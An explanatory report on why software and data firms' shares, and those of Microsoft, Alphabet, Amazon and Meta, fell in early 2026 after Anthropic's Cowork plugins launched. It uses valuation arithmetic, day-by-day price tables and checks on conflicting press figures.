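# Why AI developers' shares fell alongside the firms threatened by Anthropic's February 2026 tool

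## The tool, the companies and what a share price measures

On 30 January 2026, the AI company Anthropic released add-ons that let its assistant, Claude, do routine legal, financial and sales work. From 3 February, shares of companies that sell software and information for such work fell sharply. Shares of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell in the same weeks, although these companies build AI models themselves and would seem to benefit from more capable AI.

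Commentators attributed the two falls to different causes. According to Morningstar's *Software Stocks*, investors sold companies with valuable databases because they feared AI would disrupt those businesses, and sold Microsoft, Amazon and Meta because of the cost of AI. City AM's *The first tech wobble of 2026 revives AI bubble fears* (2026) linked the selling to renewed talk of an AI bubble, in which AI-related shares cost more than future profits can justify.

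### The eleven plugins

The add-ons, or plugins, work inside Claude Cowork, which Anthropic had launched on 12 January. A user gives Cowork access to a folder on their computer and sets it a task, and Cowork reads, edits and creates files there as it works. A plugin adapts Cowork to one kind of job. It can bundle written instructions, links to outside programs and data, short typed commands, and sub-agents that take on part of a task. According to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, all of these are ordinary files that a company can edit.

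Ten of the eleven plugins each covered a field of work: task and calendar management, search across a company's documents, sales, finance, data analysis, legal work, marketing, customer support, product management and biology research. The eleventh was a tool for making more plugins. Anthropic published them all as open source, free to copy and change, but running them in Cowork required a paid Claude subscription.

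The legal plugin is for in-house lawyers. Its main command reviews a contract against a "playbook", a text file that sets out the legal team's standard position on each type of clause, the range it will accept and the terms a senior lawyer has to see. In the sample playbook in Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, the standard liability cap is 12 months of fees, anything from 6 to 24 months is acceptable, and a contract with no cap goes to a senior lawyer. Claude marks each clause green, yellow or red and drafts new wording for the yellow and red ones. Another command sorts incoming non-disclosure agreements into those ready for standard approval, those a lawyer should check and those that need full review. The remaining commands look up existing agreements with a supplier, prepare briefings and fill in standard replies. The sample positions reflect US law, so a team in London or Amsterdam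 has to rewrite them before using them.

Anthropic said that the plugin assists with legal work but does not give legal advice, and that licensed lawyers should review its analysis before anyone relies on it, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders*.

Lawyers who worked with such tools saw little new engineering in the plugin. Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, quotes Damien Behan of the law firm Brodies, who said it was effectively a set of prompts that would run on any large language model. Behan did see a difference in Cowork's ability to read a firm's own files and connect to its other systems. Michael Kennedy of Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, told Goodman that anyone could already have built a version with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that the market paid attention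 because a polished product now carried Anthropic's name.

Anthropic's involvement mattered because it had been a supplier to legal software vendors. These vendors added instructions, clause libraries and an interface to a model maker's underlying model and sold the result to lawyers. The plugin was the first case of a model maker packaging a legal workflow in its own product, according to LawSites' *Anthropic's legal plugin for Claude Cowork may be the opening salvo* (2026). Many vendors had assumed that their supplier would stay neutral, but it was now selling to their customers.

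Investors applied the same reasoning beyond law. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, warned that legal software was only the first target and that sales, marketing or finance could be next. The same release included plugins for all three. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path*, add that Anthropic's coding tools had been changing how people write software over the previous year, which is why investors took a four-paragraph launch note so seriously.

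Buyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) disagreed about the plugin. Mark Allen, who runs legal operations at the property company Zillow, said many large companies already pay for Claude, GPT or Gemini across the whole firm, so a legal team can build on that subscription without paying for it from its own budget. He called some specialist products "glorified prompts". Sheena Ferrari, who had held similar posts at Fitbit and Zendesk, expected to have to hire someone to set the plugin up, and thought the specialist vendors had better links to other software. Andy Wishart of the contract-software maker Agiloft, who was also interviewed, saw the plugin as a first version with more to come.

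Wishart was right. In May Anthropic released twelve more legal plugins, for particular areas of practice, and more than 20 connectors to legal software. LawSites' *Anthropic goes all in on legal* (2026) called the January plugin "relatively modest" by comparison. Investors who took the first plugin as a sign that Anthropic would sell more finished work were therefore right, though that work might not displace the older vendors. By the end of February Anthropic had also announced links between Cowork and the products of DocuSign, LegalZoom and Salesforce, which fits Behan's view that it wanted other companies to build on its model more than it wanted their customers.

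### Four groups of companies

The threatened firms are those selling products that investors thought AI tools could replace. AJ Bell's *From AI winners to casualties* says that RELX, the London company that owns LexisNexis, and Thomson Reuters sell law firms subscriptions to case law, citations and regulatory material. Wolters Kluwer, in the Netherlands, sells reference material and software to lawyers, accountants and doctors. LegalZoom sells legal documents and services online. FactSet and the London Stock Exchange Group sell financial data. Salesforce (sales and customer records), Workday (personnel and payroll) and ServiceNow (handling of internal requests) sell software as a service, which customers subscribe to and use over the internet.

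"Threatened" here means that investors thought a firm was at risk, and in some cases the plugin did not do what the firm's product does. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* pointed out that the plugin had nothing to do with legal research, the core of what Thomson Reuters and RELX sell to lawyers. Saxo's *AI fear trade* (2026) similarly argues that an AI company cannot recreate the London Stock Exchange Group's real-time data.

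The four listed AI developers, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, build their own large AI models but earn most of their money from other businesses. Microsoft sells office software and rents out computing power through Azure. Alphabet sells advertising on Google and YouTube and also rents out computing power. Amazon is a retailer that also has the largest computing-rental business, and Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Investors call companies with data centres as large as theirs hyperscalers, though strictly the word means those that rent out the capacity, and Meta built its data centres largely for its own use. Microsoft is also a software company that sells subscriptions to office workers, and the S&P Software & Services Index includes it alongside Salesforce and Workday, as *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* notes.

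Chip suppliers sell to the developers. Nvidia designs the processors that train and run most large models, Arm licenses chip designs to other companies, and Samsung makes memory chips. Much of what the developers spend on data centres becomes these companies' revenue, so a cut in that spending can hurt a supplier even if it pleases a developer's shareholders.

The AI laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, sell subscriptions to their assistants and charge other companies for use of their models. Neither had listed shares in February 2026, so the share prices that moved when Anthropic released its plugins did not include Anthropic's own. Anthropic raised $30 billion from private investors on 12 February, at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Goodman. It listed on 19 November, when it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Combs (2026) in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*.

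### What a share price measures

A share is a claim on part of the cash a company will produce for its owners. Analysts measure that cash as free cash flow, which is the cash from running the business minus capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips). A company that generates 150 in cash from its operations and spends 50 on a data centre has a free cash flow of 100.

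Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years of its use, so only a small part of it is deducted from the first year's profit, even though the cash has already been spent. A company can therefore report record profits while its free cash flow shrinks. This matters for the listed AI developers because the bank UBS estimated that their capital expenditure for 2026, together with that of the software company Oracle, would be $700 billion.

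Cash that arrives later is worth less today, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime and because promised money may never come. The discount rate expresses this as a yearly percentage. At 8%, a payment of 100 due in a year is worth 100 / 1.08, or 92.59, now. To value a company, an investor discounts every future year's free cash flow in this way and adds up the results. With discount rate *r* and cash flow growing at a steady rate *g*:

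price = cash flow / (1 + r) + cash flow × (1 + g) / (1 + r)² + cash flow × (1 + g)² / (1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g) / (1 + r). So long as growth stays below the discount rate, the terms shrink and the endless sum comes to something short:

**price = cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)**

Here "cash flow" means the company's free cash flow over the coming year, and "price" means the total value of its shares. Dividing that value by the number of shares gives the price of one share. The formula ignores debt and assumes a constant growth rate, which no real company has, but it shows how much a price depends on the distant future.

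If a threatened firm has a cash flow of 100, a discount rate of 8% and expected growth of 4%, its shares are worth 100 / (0.08 − 0.04), or 2,500. If investors see a new AI tool and lower their growth forecast to 3%, the shares are worth 100 / (0.08 − 0.03), or 2,000. The shares have lost 20% of their value, even though the firm has lost no customers and this year's profit is unchanged.

Of that loss, 497.50 comes from year four onwards. The first three years' cash flows make up about 268 of the original 2,500, and the lower growth rate reduces them by only 2.50. Toby Ogg of JPMorgan said investors were worried about long-term growth, well beyond the usual three-year forecasts, according to The Star's *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026). Good results for the current year do little to ease that worry.

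In the middle of the month, RELX reported a 9% rise in operating profit for 2025 and said AI would drive its growth for years, but its shares were still about a third lower than a month earlier, according to *A hard lesson for software stocks as AI bots rise up* (Clarke, 2026). In the example, which does not use RELX's own numbers, cutting expected growth from 4% to 2% is enough to lower the share price by a third. Kennedy described the same effect when he called the selling "more a bet against future growth than against survival".

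The faster a company was expected to grow, the more its share price falls when that expected growth rate is cut by one percentage point. A cut from 6% to 5% takes a third off the price, while a cut from 1% to zero takes off an eighth. Shares that had been expensive because of their expected growth therefore had the furthest to fall.

Uncertainty can lower a share price as much as bad news does. If investors still expect 4% growth but want a return of 9% instead of 8%, because they no longer trust their own forecasts, the price again drops to 2,000. Saxo said the selling felt like a "fire sale", with investors suddenly lacking confidence in the companies' business models. That description suggests doubt more than lower growth forecasts. It is impossible to tell the two apart from the price alone, because the discount rate and the growth rate enter the formula only through the difference between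 them.

The formula also can't be used to check whether investors got the growth rate right. Morningstar agreed that the risk was slower growth but left its valuations of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer unchanged. Legal work brought in 45% of operating profit at Thomson Reuters but only 10% to 13% at the other two. RELX's shares fell 14% on 3 February. If value is roughly proportional to profit, that drop was more than its entire legal business was worth. Investors had either marked down its other databases as well or were selling without much regard to what the plugin did.

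### Software priced by the user

There was a more specific reason to expect slower growth at the software companies. Many business software vendors charge per user, or "seat". A customer with 1,000 users at $50 a month each pays $600,000 a year. If AI lets 800 people do the same work, and the customer does not replace the 200 who leave, the bill drops to $480,000. The vendor loses a fifth of its revenue from that customer, even though the customer is still happy with the software.

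An AI tool can therefore hurt a software company without copying its product. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* says that AI may reproduce what the software does, or that AI agents may replace the people who use it. Agents also weaken customer loyalty, because staff who have learned one vendor's screens and menus resist switching, while an agent that can operate unfamiliar programs doesn't depend on that training.

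There has been at least one well-known case of copying. In December 2025 Lee Robinson of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, wrote that his company had replaced Sanity, a paid system for managing web pages, with one it built itself, saving tens of thousands of dollars in fees. Knut Melvær of Sanity replied that the product also helped people work together, which Cursor's replacement could not easily match. Cursor is also an unusual customer, because it is a software company with AI engineers to spare.

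The fear about seats depends on how many office jobs AI removes. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) cites a 2025 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could cut entry-level jobs in the United States by half within five years. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush told Zahn that he did not see large companies leaving their established vendors over the plugins, because moving thousands of employees to new tools is hard. That answers the worry about copying better than the worry about seats, since a company can keep its vendor and still need fewer subscriptions. Vendors could respond by charging for work done instead of for each user, but they would have to persuade customers to accept the new price.

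In the first week of February, all of this was still a forecast. Ford and Reinicke noted that Salesforce and ServiceNow had not missed their earnings targets or told investors that they were losing customers because of AI.

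## Which shares fell, on which days and by how much

Software shares were already falling when Anthropic released its plugins, and the largest one-day fall at any of the four listed AI developers came the day before the release. After the release, the threatened firms fell most on 3 February, while Amazon's biggest fall came on 6 February, when software shares were rising.

The percentages below are changes from one day's close to the next, unless the entry gives another period. Most of the figures for the developers and for software shares as a group come from Briefing.com's daily *Stock Market Update* (2026). "Software fund" means an iShares fund that holds a wide range of software companies. It is a rough measure of the threatened firms, because it leaves out publishers such as RELX and includes Microsoft.

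| Date | News | Threatened firms | Listed AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Jan | Microsoft and Meta report results after the close | S&P software index begins a seven-day run of falls | Microsoft closes at $481.63, Meta at $668.73 |
| 29 Jan | First trading after those results | Software fund −4.9%, ServiceNow −9.9% | Microsoft −10.0%, Meta +10.4% |
| 30 Jan and 2 Feb | Anthropic releases the plugins on 30 Jan | S&P software index falls on both days | Over the two days: Microsoft −2.3%, Meta −4.3% |
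| 3 Feb | Press reports link the selling to the plugins | Thomson Reuters nearly −18% (during trading), RELX −14%, Wolters Kluwer about −13%, London Stock Exchange Group −13%, software fund −4.6% | Microsoft −2.9%, Alphabet −1.2%, Amazon −1.8%, Meta −2.1% |
| 4 Feb | Alphabet gives its spending forecast after the close | Software fund −1.8% | Microsoft +0.7%, Alphabet −2.2%, Amazon −2.4% |
| 5 Feb | Anthropic releases a new model; Amazon gives its spending forecast after the close | Software fund −5.0%, ServiceNow −7.6% | Microsoft −5.0%, Alphabet −0.6%, Amazon −4.4%; Meta −3.1% over 4 and 5 Feb |
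| 6 Feb | First trading after Amazon's forecast | Software fund +3.5% | Microsoft +1.9%, Alphabet −2.5%, Amazon −5.6%, Meta −1.3% |
| 9 Feb | News of an insurer's app inside ChatGPT | Software fund +3.2%, insurance broker Willis Towers Watson −12.1% | Microsoft +3.1%, Alphabet +0.4%, Amazon −0.8%, Meta +2.4% |
| 10 Feb | UBS downgrades technology shares | Software fund +0.4% | Microsoft −0.1%, Alphabet −1.8%, Amazon −0.9%, Meta −1.0% |
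| 12 Feb | Investors react to Cisco's warning about memory-chip prices | Software fund −2.7%, freight broker C.H. Robinson −14.5% | Amazon −2.2%, Meta −2.8%; Alphabet −2.9% over 11 and 12 Feb |
| 13 Feb | US inflation comes in below forecasts | Software fund +2.2% | Alphabet −1.1%, Amazon −0.4%, Meta −1.5% |

### Before the plugins

Microsoft and Meta published their quarterly results on the same evening, and both planned to spend heavily on AI. The next day, Microsoft's shares fell by a tenth even though its profit beat forecasts, because investors disliked the spending and had hoped for faster growth in its cloud business. The company lost $357 billion in market value, the second-largest one-day loss any company had suffered, according to *Stock Market Today, Jan. 29* (2026). Meta's shares rose by a tenth because it forecast more revenue than analysts had expected.

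Software companies' shares fell along with Microsoft's. ServiceNow's lost almost 10% even though its results were better than forecast, and the software fund dropped to its lowest price since the previous April. In Germany, SAP's forecast for cloud revenue disappointed investors, and its shares lost more than 16% that week, as Indyk and Masoni (2026) reported.

The S&P software index's run of losses began even earlier. Malay Mail (2026) reported that 3 February was its fifth losing day in a row. Markets were closed over the weekend, so the first loss came on 28 January, two days before Anthropic released the plugins and a few hours before Microsoft published its results.

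Some threatened firms had been losing value for much longer. Thomson Reuters shares fell about 22% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). By the afternoon of 3 February they were down 33% for 2026, including a drop of nearly 18% that day. They must therefore have lost about 18% earlier in the year, so the fall on 3 February accounted for only around half of the year's loss up to that point.

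### The falls of 3 February

Anthropic released the plugins on a Friday. Investors could trade on the news that day and on Monday, but the first large falls came on Tuesday. They started in Europe, where RELX and Wolters Kluwer led the declines (Marchese, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*). Thomson Reuters followed in Toronto.

The selling quickly spread beyond the legal sector. *AI software sell-off* (Evans, 2026) reported that London Stock Exchange Group fell 13%, Experian 8% and the accounting-software company Sage 6%. In the United States, FactSet fell 10.5%, LegalZoom 19.7% and the advertising group Omnicom 11.2%.

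Estimates of how far US software shares fell that day range from 3.8% to 6%, depending on the companies included. The S&P software index fell 3.8%. A Goldman Sachs basket of software shares fell 6%, its worst day since the previous April, according to LawFuel's *Legal AI's First Reality Check* (2026). A similar index of financial services firms fell almost 7%.

The developers' shares fell much less. *Stock Market Update* for 3 February lists falls of 2.87% for Microsoft, 2.08% for Meta, 1.79% for Amazon and 1.22% for Alphabet. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, fell 0.84%, so Alphabet did only slightly worse than the market. RELX's percentage fall was more than eleven times Alphabet's. Any single explanation for why both groups fell that day would also have to account for this gap.

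In the S&P 500, rising shares outnumbered falling ones by 1.2 to one. Investors bought shares in energy companies, makers of household goods and Walmart, whose market value passed $1 trillion that day.

Other news moved technology shares too. Nvidia fell 2.85% on the day Reuters reported that OpenAI was exploring alternatives to Nvidia's chips. PayPal lost a fifth of its value after a poor profit forecast. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, rose almost 7% on strong results, so investors did not sell every software company that day.

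### How the two groups parted

On 4 February Microsoft's shares rose slightly while the software fund fell again. Chipmakers fell further. AMD, a rival of Nvidia, lost 17.3% although its results and revenue forecast both beat analysts' expectations, according to *Stock Market Update* for that day. Choe (2026), in *S&P rings up 5th loss in 6 days*, reported that more than twice as many S&P 500 companies rose as fell.

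Alphabet's shares fell 2.2% that day. That evening, the company published its results and forecast capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. Amazon forecast about $200 billion on the evening of 5 February. Its shares had lost 8.3% in the three trading days before the announcement.

Software and the developers moved together for those three days. Over the next three they separated:

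| | Close on 2 Feb to close on 5 Feb | Close on 5 Feb to close on 10 Feb |
|---|---|---|
| Software fund | −11.0% | +7.2% |
| Microsoft | −7.0% | +5.0% |
| Meta | −5.1% | +0.1% |
| Alphabet | −3.9% | −3.8% |
| Amazon | −8.3% | −7.1% |

By 10 February the software fund had regained more than half of its losses. Microsoft, which is part of the fund, recovered with it, while Alphabet and Amazon kept falling. *Stock Market Update* for 6 February describes the same spending forecasts that worried Amazon's shareholders as good news for chipmakers, and Nvidia rose 7.9%.

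Amazon's shares closed lower on all nine trading days from 3 to 13 February, their longest losing streak in about 20 years, according to *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026). The shares lost about $44, roughly $20 of it before Amazon published its spending forecast and $24 afterwards. The forecast can therefore explain at most part of the decline, unless investors had guessed it in advance.

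Selling resumed on 12 February, much of it in companies with little connection to legal software. Among freight brokers, C.H. Robinson fell 14.5% and Expeditors International fell 13.2%. AppLovin, which sells advertising software, lost 19.7% after reporting good results and raising its forecast. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, described investors selling shares in companies that looked like possible losers from AI. Cisco, which makes network equipment, instead fell 12.3% because it had warned that higher memory-chip prices would cut into its profit margins. That warning also weighed on Dell and Apple.

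The groups moved in opposite directions again the next day, when software shares rose 2.2% while Meta, Alphabet and Amazon slipped, according to *Stock Market Update* for 13 February.

### Lows, closes and after-hours prices

Many of the figures for these days conflict because they are based on prices from different hours. A share's low for the day can be well below its closing price, and news agencies publish several versions of a story during trading.

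RELX fell as much as 17% on 3 February and closed 14% lower. Indyk and Masoni reported earlier that day that Thomson Reuters was down just over 14%, and Marchese reported a fall of more than 17% shortly before noon in New York. Reuters later reported a fall of nearly 18%, but described the shares as "on track" for a record daily loss, so trading had not finished. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell as much as 2.4% and closed 1.6% lower.

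The developers' measured losses also depended on the time of day. Indyk and Masoni found Meta and Alphabet "down only marginally" when they wrote, but Meta closed down 2.1%. Microsoft was down 12.1% at eleven in the morning on 29 January, according to *Stock Market Update*, and closed down 10%. Alphabet fell by as much as 5% on the morning after its spending forecast but recovered almost all of that by the close.

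Prices after the close are even less reliable, because few people trade then. The Standard's *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026) reported that Amazon lost 4.4% on 5 February and "another 10%" that evening, which together would be a fall of about 14%. Amazon closed 5.6% lower the next trading day, and its loss over the two days was 9.7%.

### City AM's "first tech wobble of 2026"

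On 13 February the London newspaper City AM called the selling the "first tech wobble of 2026" in a headline. The article first describes the legal tool and the falls in London and Amsterdam, then Wall Street's losses on 12 February, when the S&P 500 fell 1.57% and the Nasdaq composite, which covers all the shares on that exchange, fell 2.04%.

"Wobble" describes the movement in the indexes, but not the falls in LegalZoom, Thomson Reuters or even Amazon. On 12 February the S&P 500 stood about 2% below its 29 January level, and the FTSE 100 index of large London companies was still gaining.

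City AM reports smaller first falls than Reuters and Evans do. It puts RELX down by close to 11% rather than 14%, Wolters Kluwer by almost 9% rather than 13%, and London Stock Exchange Group by just over 7% rather than 13%. Prices from earlier in the day would explain the difference, though City AM does not give a time.

City AM's article wrongly puts the losses of Thursday 12 February "exactly one week after the fact". Anthropic had released the plugins 13 days earlier, on 30 January, and the first large falls came on 3 February. On 5 February, exactly a week before the losses, Anthropic launched a version of Claude aimed at financial analysis, and shares of financial services companies fell, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). City AM may have confused the two releases, but this is a guess, because its article doesn't mention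 the second one.

The article also mentions Microsoft's fall of almost 10% and Meta's jump of more than 10% without giving the date. Both happened on 29 January, before Anthropic's tool existed, but the article mentions them after describing the tool, so a reader could easily think the tool caused them.

Other reports contain smaller slips about the launch. Briefing.com's *After Hours Report* (2026) for 4 February lists the contract-reviewing tool among that day's company news, five days after its release. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) gives the right date, 30 January, but calls the product Claude Workspace. The date matters because a launch on 3 or 4 February would make the market's reaction look immediate, when the plugins had been available for two trading days before the large falls began.

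### Totals that overlap

Reports of the total loss run from $300 billion to $1.5 trillion. They cover different companies over different periods:

- Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity*, gave $300 billion for software and financial services shares in the week of 3 February.
- Ford and Reinicke counted almost $1 trillion over seven days for the companies in the iShares software fund.
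- Wittenstein and Vlastelica put the loss at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at nearly $1.5 trillion by mid-February.

Ford and Reinicke published the trillion-dollar figure on the morning of 5 February, so the seven days it covers include Microsoft's results. Microsoft is in the fund, and its $357 billion loss in market value on 29 January would make up more than a third of the total. Four days after their article, Olson (2026), in *Claude AI May Make Analyst Groupthink Even Worse*, wrote of a "$1 trillion rout" triggered by Anthropic's legal and financial tools. If that is the same trillion, much of it was lost before Anthropic released either tool.

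The $1 trillion loss for software and the $1.5 trillion loss for the developers can't be added together, because both include Microsoft. The $1.5 trillion figure also has no single starting date. Wittenstein and Vlastelica measure Microsoft and Amazon from 28 January, Alphabet from a recent peak, and Meta from the high it reached after its results. Meta was down 13% from that high and about 4% from its price before the results.

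### What the order of events rules out

The plugins cannot have caused the falls of 28 and 29 January, which included Microsoft's worst day, ServiceNow's 10% loss and the start of the decline in the S&P software index. Microsoft's shares fell by a little over 16% between 28 January and mid-February, and about three-fifths of that loss came on its worst day, the day after its results.

The same reasoning limits the other main explanation, the companies' spending plans. Alphabet and Amazon both fell on 3 February, before either had published its spending forecast. Investors cannot have been reacting to those forecasts that day, although Microsoft's and Meta's plans were already public.

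If investors expect an event, it can move shares before it happens, so the dates are weaker evidence against it as a cause. Shareholders knew that Alphabet and Amazon would report that week, and Malay Mail described the market as on edge about it, so some of them may have sold early to avoid bad news about spending. Investors were also worried about AI tools before the plugins came out on 30 January. Claude Cowork had been on sale since 12 January, and investors who sold ServiceNow on the 29th could have had it in mind without knowing that a legal plugin would come out the next day.

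## How spending plans lowered the AI developers' own value

Amazon (2026) reported on 5 February that its net profit rose 31% to $77.7 billion in 2025, while its free cash flow fell 71% to $11.2 billion. The company bought $131.8 billion of property and equipment during the year but deducted only $65.8 billion from profit for depreciation (the year's share of the cost of equipment) and similar charges. In the same release, it forecast capital expenditure of about $200 billion for 2026.

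Hawtin, an investor quoted in Invezz (2026), said that Amazon's shareholders were giving up $60 billion of cash flow today for an uncertain amount later, so they should pay less for the shares. That would be a reason to sell Amazon even if Anthropic had not released a legal plugin.

### What an extra 80 has to earn

The company in the earlier example takes in 150 from its operations and spends 50 on a data centre, which leaves free cash flow of 100. Suppose it now spends an extra 80 on AI servers that last five years.

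The company's free cash flow for the year drops from 100 to 20. Its profit drops by only 16 a year for five years, because each year's accounts include a fifth of the cost. To keep paying shareholders 60 a year in dividends and share buybacks, the company has to borrow 40 or take it from savings, and a loan adds interest.

Whether the company is now worth more or less depends on what the servers bring in after electricity, staff and tax. If that income is *x* a year and the discount rate is 8%, the spending breaks even when

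80 = x / 1.08 + x / 1.08² + x / 1.08³ + x / 1.08⁴ + x / 1.08⁵

The right-hand side equals 3.993x, so x is 80 / 3.993, or **about 20 a year**. The servers therefore have to bring in about 100 over five years to repay 80 spent today. The company gains about 20 in value if they bring in 25 a year, and loses about 20 if they bring in 15.

Servers can add to profit and still lose shareholders money. If they bring in 18 a year, they add 2 to yearly profit after depreciation of 16. But five yearly payments of 18 are worth only 72 today, which is 8 less than the servers cost.

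The break-even figure also depends on things that nobody knows when the company places the order:

| Assumption | Income needed each year |
|---|---|
| Servers last five years, discount rate 8% | 20.0 |
| Discount rate 10% instead | 21.1 |
| Servers last four years | 24.2 |
| Servers last three years | 31.0 |
| Servers last five years but earn nothing in the first | 26.1 |

A shorter useful life reduces a server's value far more than a higher discount rate does. AI chips improve quickly, so a server can stop making money long before it breaks down.

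One year of wasted spending does little harm to a company's value. With expected growth of 4%, the example company was worth 2,500. If the servers never earn anything, it loses 80, or about 3% of its value, even though its free cash flow for the year falls by 80%. It would take more than three such years to justify a 10% fall in the shares. Investors who sell that heavily must expect the overspending to continue, or have other reasons.

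### What the four companies reported

The figures below come from Microsoft (2026), Meta (2026), Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) and Amazon. Microsoft's figures cover only October to December 2025, because its financial year ends in June. The spending and cash figures for the other three cover all of 2025.

| Company | Capital expenditure | Forecast | Cash from operations | Free cash flow | Revenue growth, last quarter | Shares the next day |
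|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $37.5bn | Below $37.5bn for January to March | $35.8bn | $5.9bn | Azure +39% | −10.0% |
| Meta | $72.2bn | $115bn to $135bn for 2026 | $115.8bn | $43.6bn | Advertising +24% | +10.4% |
| Alphabet | $91.4bn | $175bn to $185bn for 2026 | $164.7bn | $73.3bn | Google Cloud +48% | −0.6% |
| Amazon | $131.8bn | About $200bn for 2026 | $139.5bn | $11.2bn | Amazon Web Services +24% | −5.6% |

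Microsoft's revenue of $81.3 billion beat analysts' forecast of $80.3 billion, but its capital expenditure rose 66% from a year earlier, according to GeekWire. About two-thirds of that spending was on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Azure grew 39%, and Microsoft forecast slightly slower growth for the next quarter. (City AM attributes the 39% to Intelligent Cloud, the division that contains Azure, but that division grew 29%.) Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft also warned it would be short of capacity until at least June.

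On the results call, the Morgan Stanley analyst Keith Weiss told Microsoft's executives that spending was growing faster than investors had expected and Azure perhaps a little slower, and he asked what return the spending would bring. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, replied that Microsoft supplies its own Copilot assistants and its researchers with processors first, and Azure gets the rest. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the new graphics processors from the previous two quarters. Her answer explains Azure's growth rate but leaves the return on the spending unclear, because the processors used for Copilot and research also have to earn back their cost.

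Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein asked about the servers' later years, since Microsoft depreciates servers over six years but the contracts in its backlog (revenue customers have agreed to pay in future) last two and a half years on average. Hood answered that shorter contracts for office software bring the average down. She said customers had already signed up for most of the useful life of many of the processors Microsoft was buying, and its largest customers had signed up for all of it. If so, Microsoft is unlikely to be left with idle processors as long as those customers can pay. OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of the backlog.

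Alphabet's spending forecast was the biggest surprise. Analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026), about $60 billion less than the middle of Alphabet's range. But Google Cloud's growth had sped up, and its operating margin had risen from 17.5% to 30.1% in a year. Its backlog grew 55% in three months, to $240 billion. The spending was also starting to show in Alphabet's accounts as depreciation, which rose 38% in 2025, to $21.1 billion, and which Alphabet expected to rise faster in 2026.

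Analysts had expected Amazon's capital expenditure to be $146.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), or about $150 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026). Amazon Web Services, its computing-rental business, grew at its fastest rate in 13 quarters. However, Amazon forecast operating profit of $16.5 billion to $21.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026, below the analysts' estimate of $22 billion reported by Cyprus Mail (2026). Shareholders therefore learned of both the higher spending and the weaker profit forecast that evening, and it is impossible to tell from the share price how much each one mattered.

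### Why Meta's shares rose

Meta's shares rose 10.4% the day after it gave its spending range for 2026, although it had done most of the things that were supposed to worry investors. The middle of that range was 73% above its spending in 2025. Its free cash flow had fallen from $52.1 billion to $43.6 billion, and its long-term debt had doubled to $58.7 billion. In the last quarter its costs grew 40% while its revenue grew 24%, and it bought back none of its own shares.

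Meta had also told investors that it expected operating profit in 2026 to exceed the $83.3 billion of 2025, even though it expected total expenses to rise from $117.7 billion to between $162 billion and $169 billion. Both forecasts can come true only if revenue reaches at least $245 billion, 22% more than in 2025. Meta's revenue forecast for the current quarter was already higher than analysts had expected.

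Investors were therefore not selling simply because spending was high. The size of the increase doesn't explain the share price moves either. Alphabet planned to roughly double its spending and its shares hardly moved the next day, while Amazon planned an increase of about 52%, the smallest of the three, and its shares fell 5.6%.

The share price reactions make more sense when compared with what investors already expected than when compared with growth alone. Azure grew faster than Meta's advertising, yet Microsoft had by far the worst day. Meta's investors learned of higher spending and higher revenue. Microsoft's investors learned of higher spending for about the growth they had already counted on, which makes each share worth less. Alphabet announced much more spending than investors expected, but also a large improvement in its cloud business, and the effects on its share price nearly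 cancelled out on the first day.

UBS similarly concluded that investors now rewarded AI spending only when it came with strong revenue growth. Dave Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told Cyprus Mail that the market disliked so much capital expenditure "for these growth rates". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, objected that 24% growth is harder for Amazon Web Services, with yearly revenue of $142 billion, than a higher rate is for a smaller rival. In dollars he was right, since it added about $6.9 billion of quarterly revenue over the year and Google Cloud added about $5.7 billion. But Amazon was also planning to spend more than Alphabet.

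Meta is an imperfect comparison because it sells advertising, so it was not exposed to the fear that had already reached ServiceNow and the rest of the software sector. Some of Microsoft's 10% loss may have come from that fear rather than from its spending. By mid-February, Meta's shares had also lost their gain and fallen below their price before the results, though the company had not raised its forecast again.

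Virginia Business' *Amazon shares slide as $200 billion outlay fans fears over AI returns* (2026) estimated that Amazon's 9% drop during trading on 6 February would cost shareholders about $200 billion. At that rate, the 5.6% drop at the close was worth roughly $125 billion. Amazon's spending forecast exceeded expectations by only about $50 billion, so even investors who thought all the extra money was wasted had no reason, on that ground alone, to take $125 billion off the company's value.

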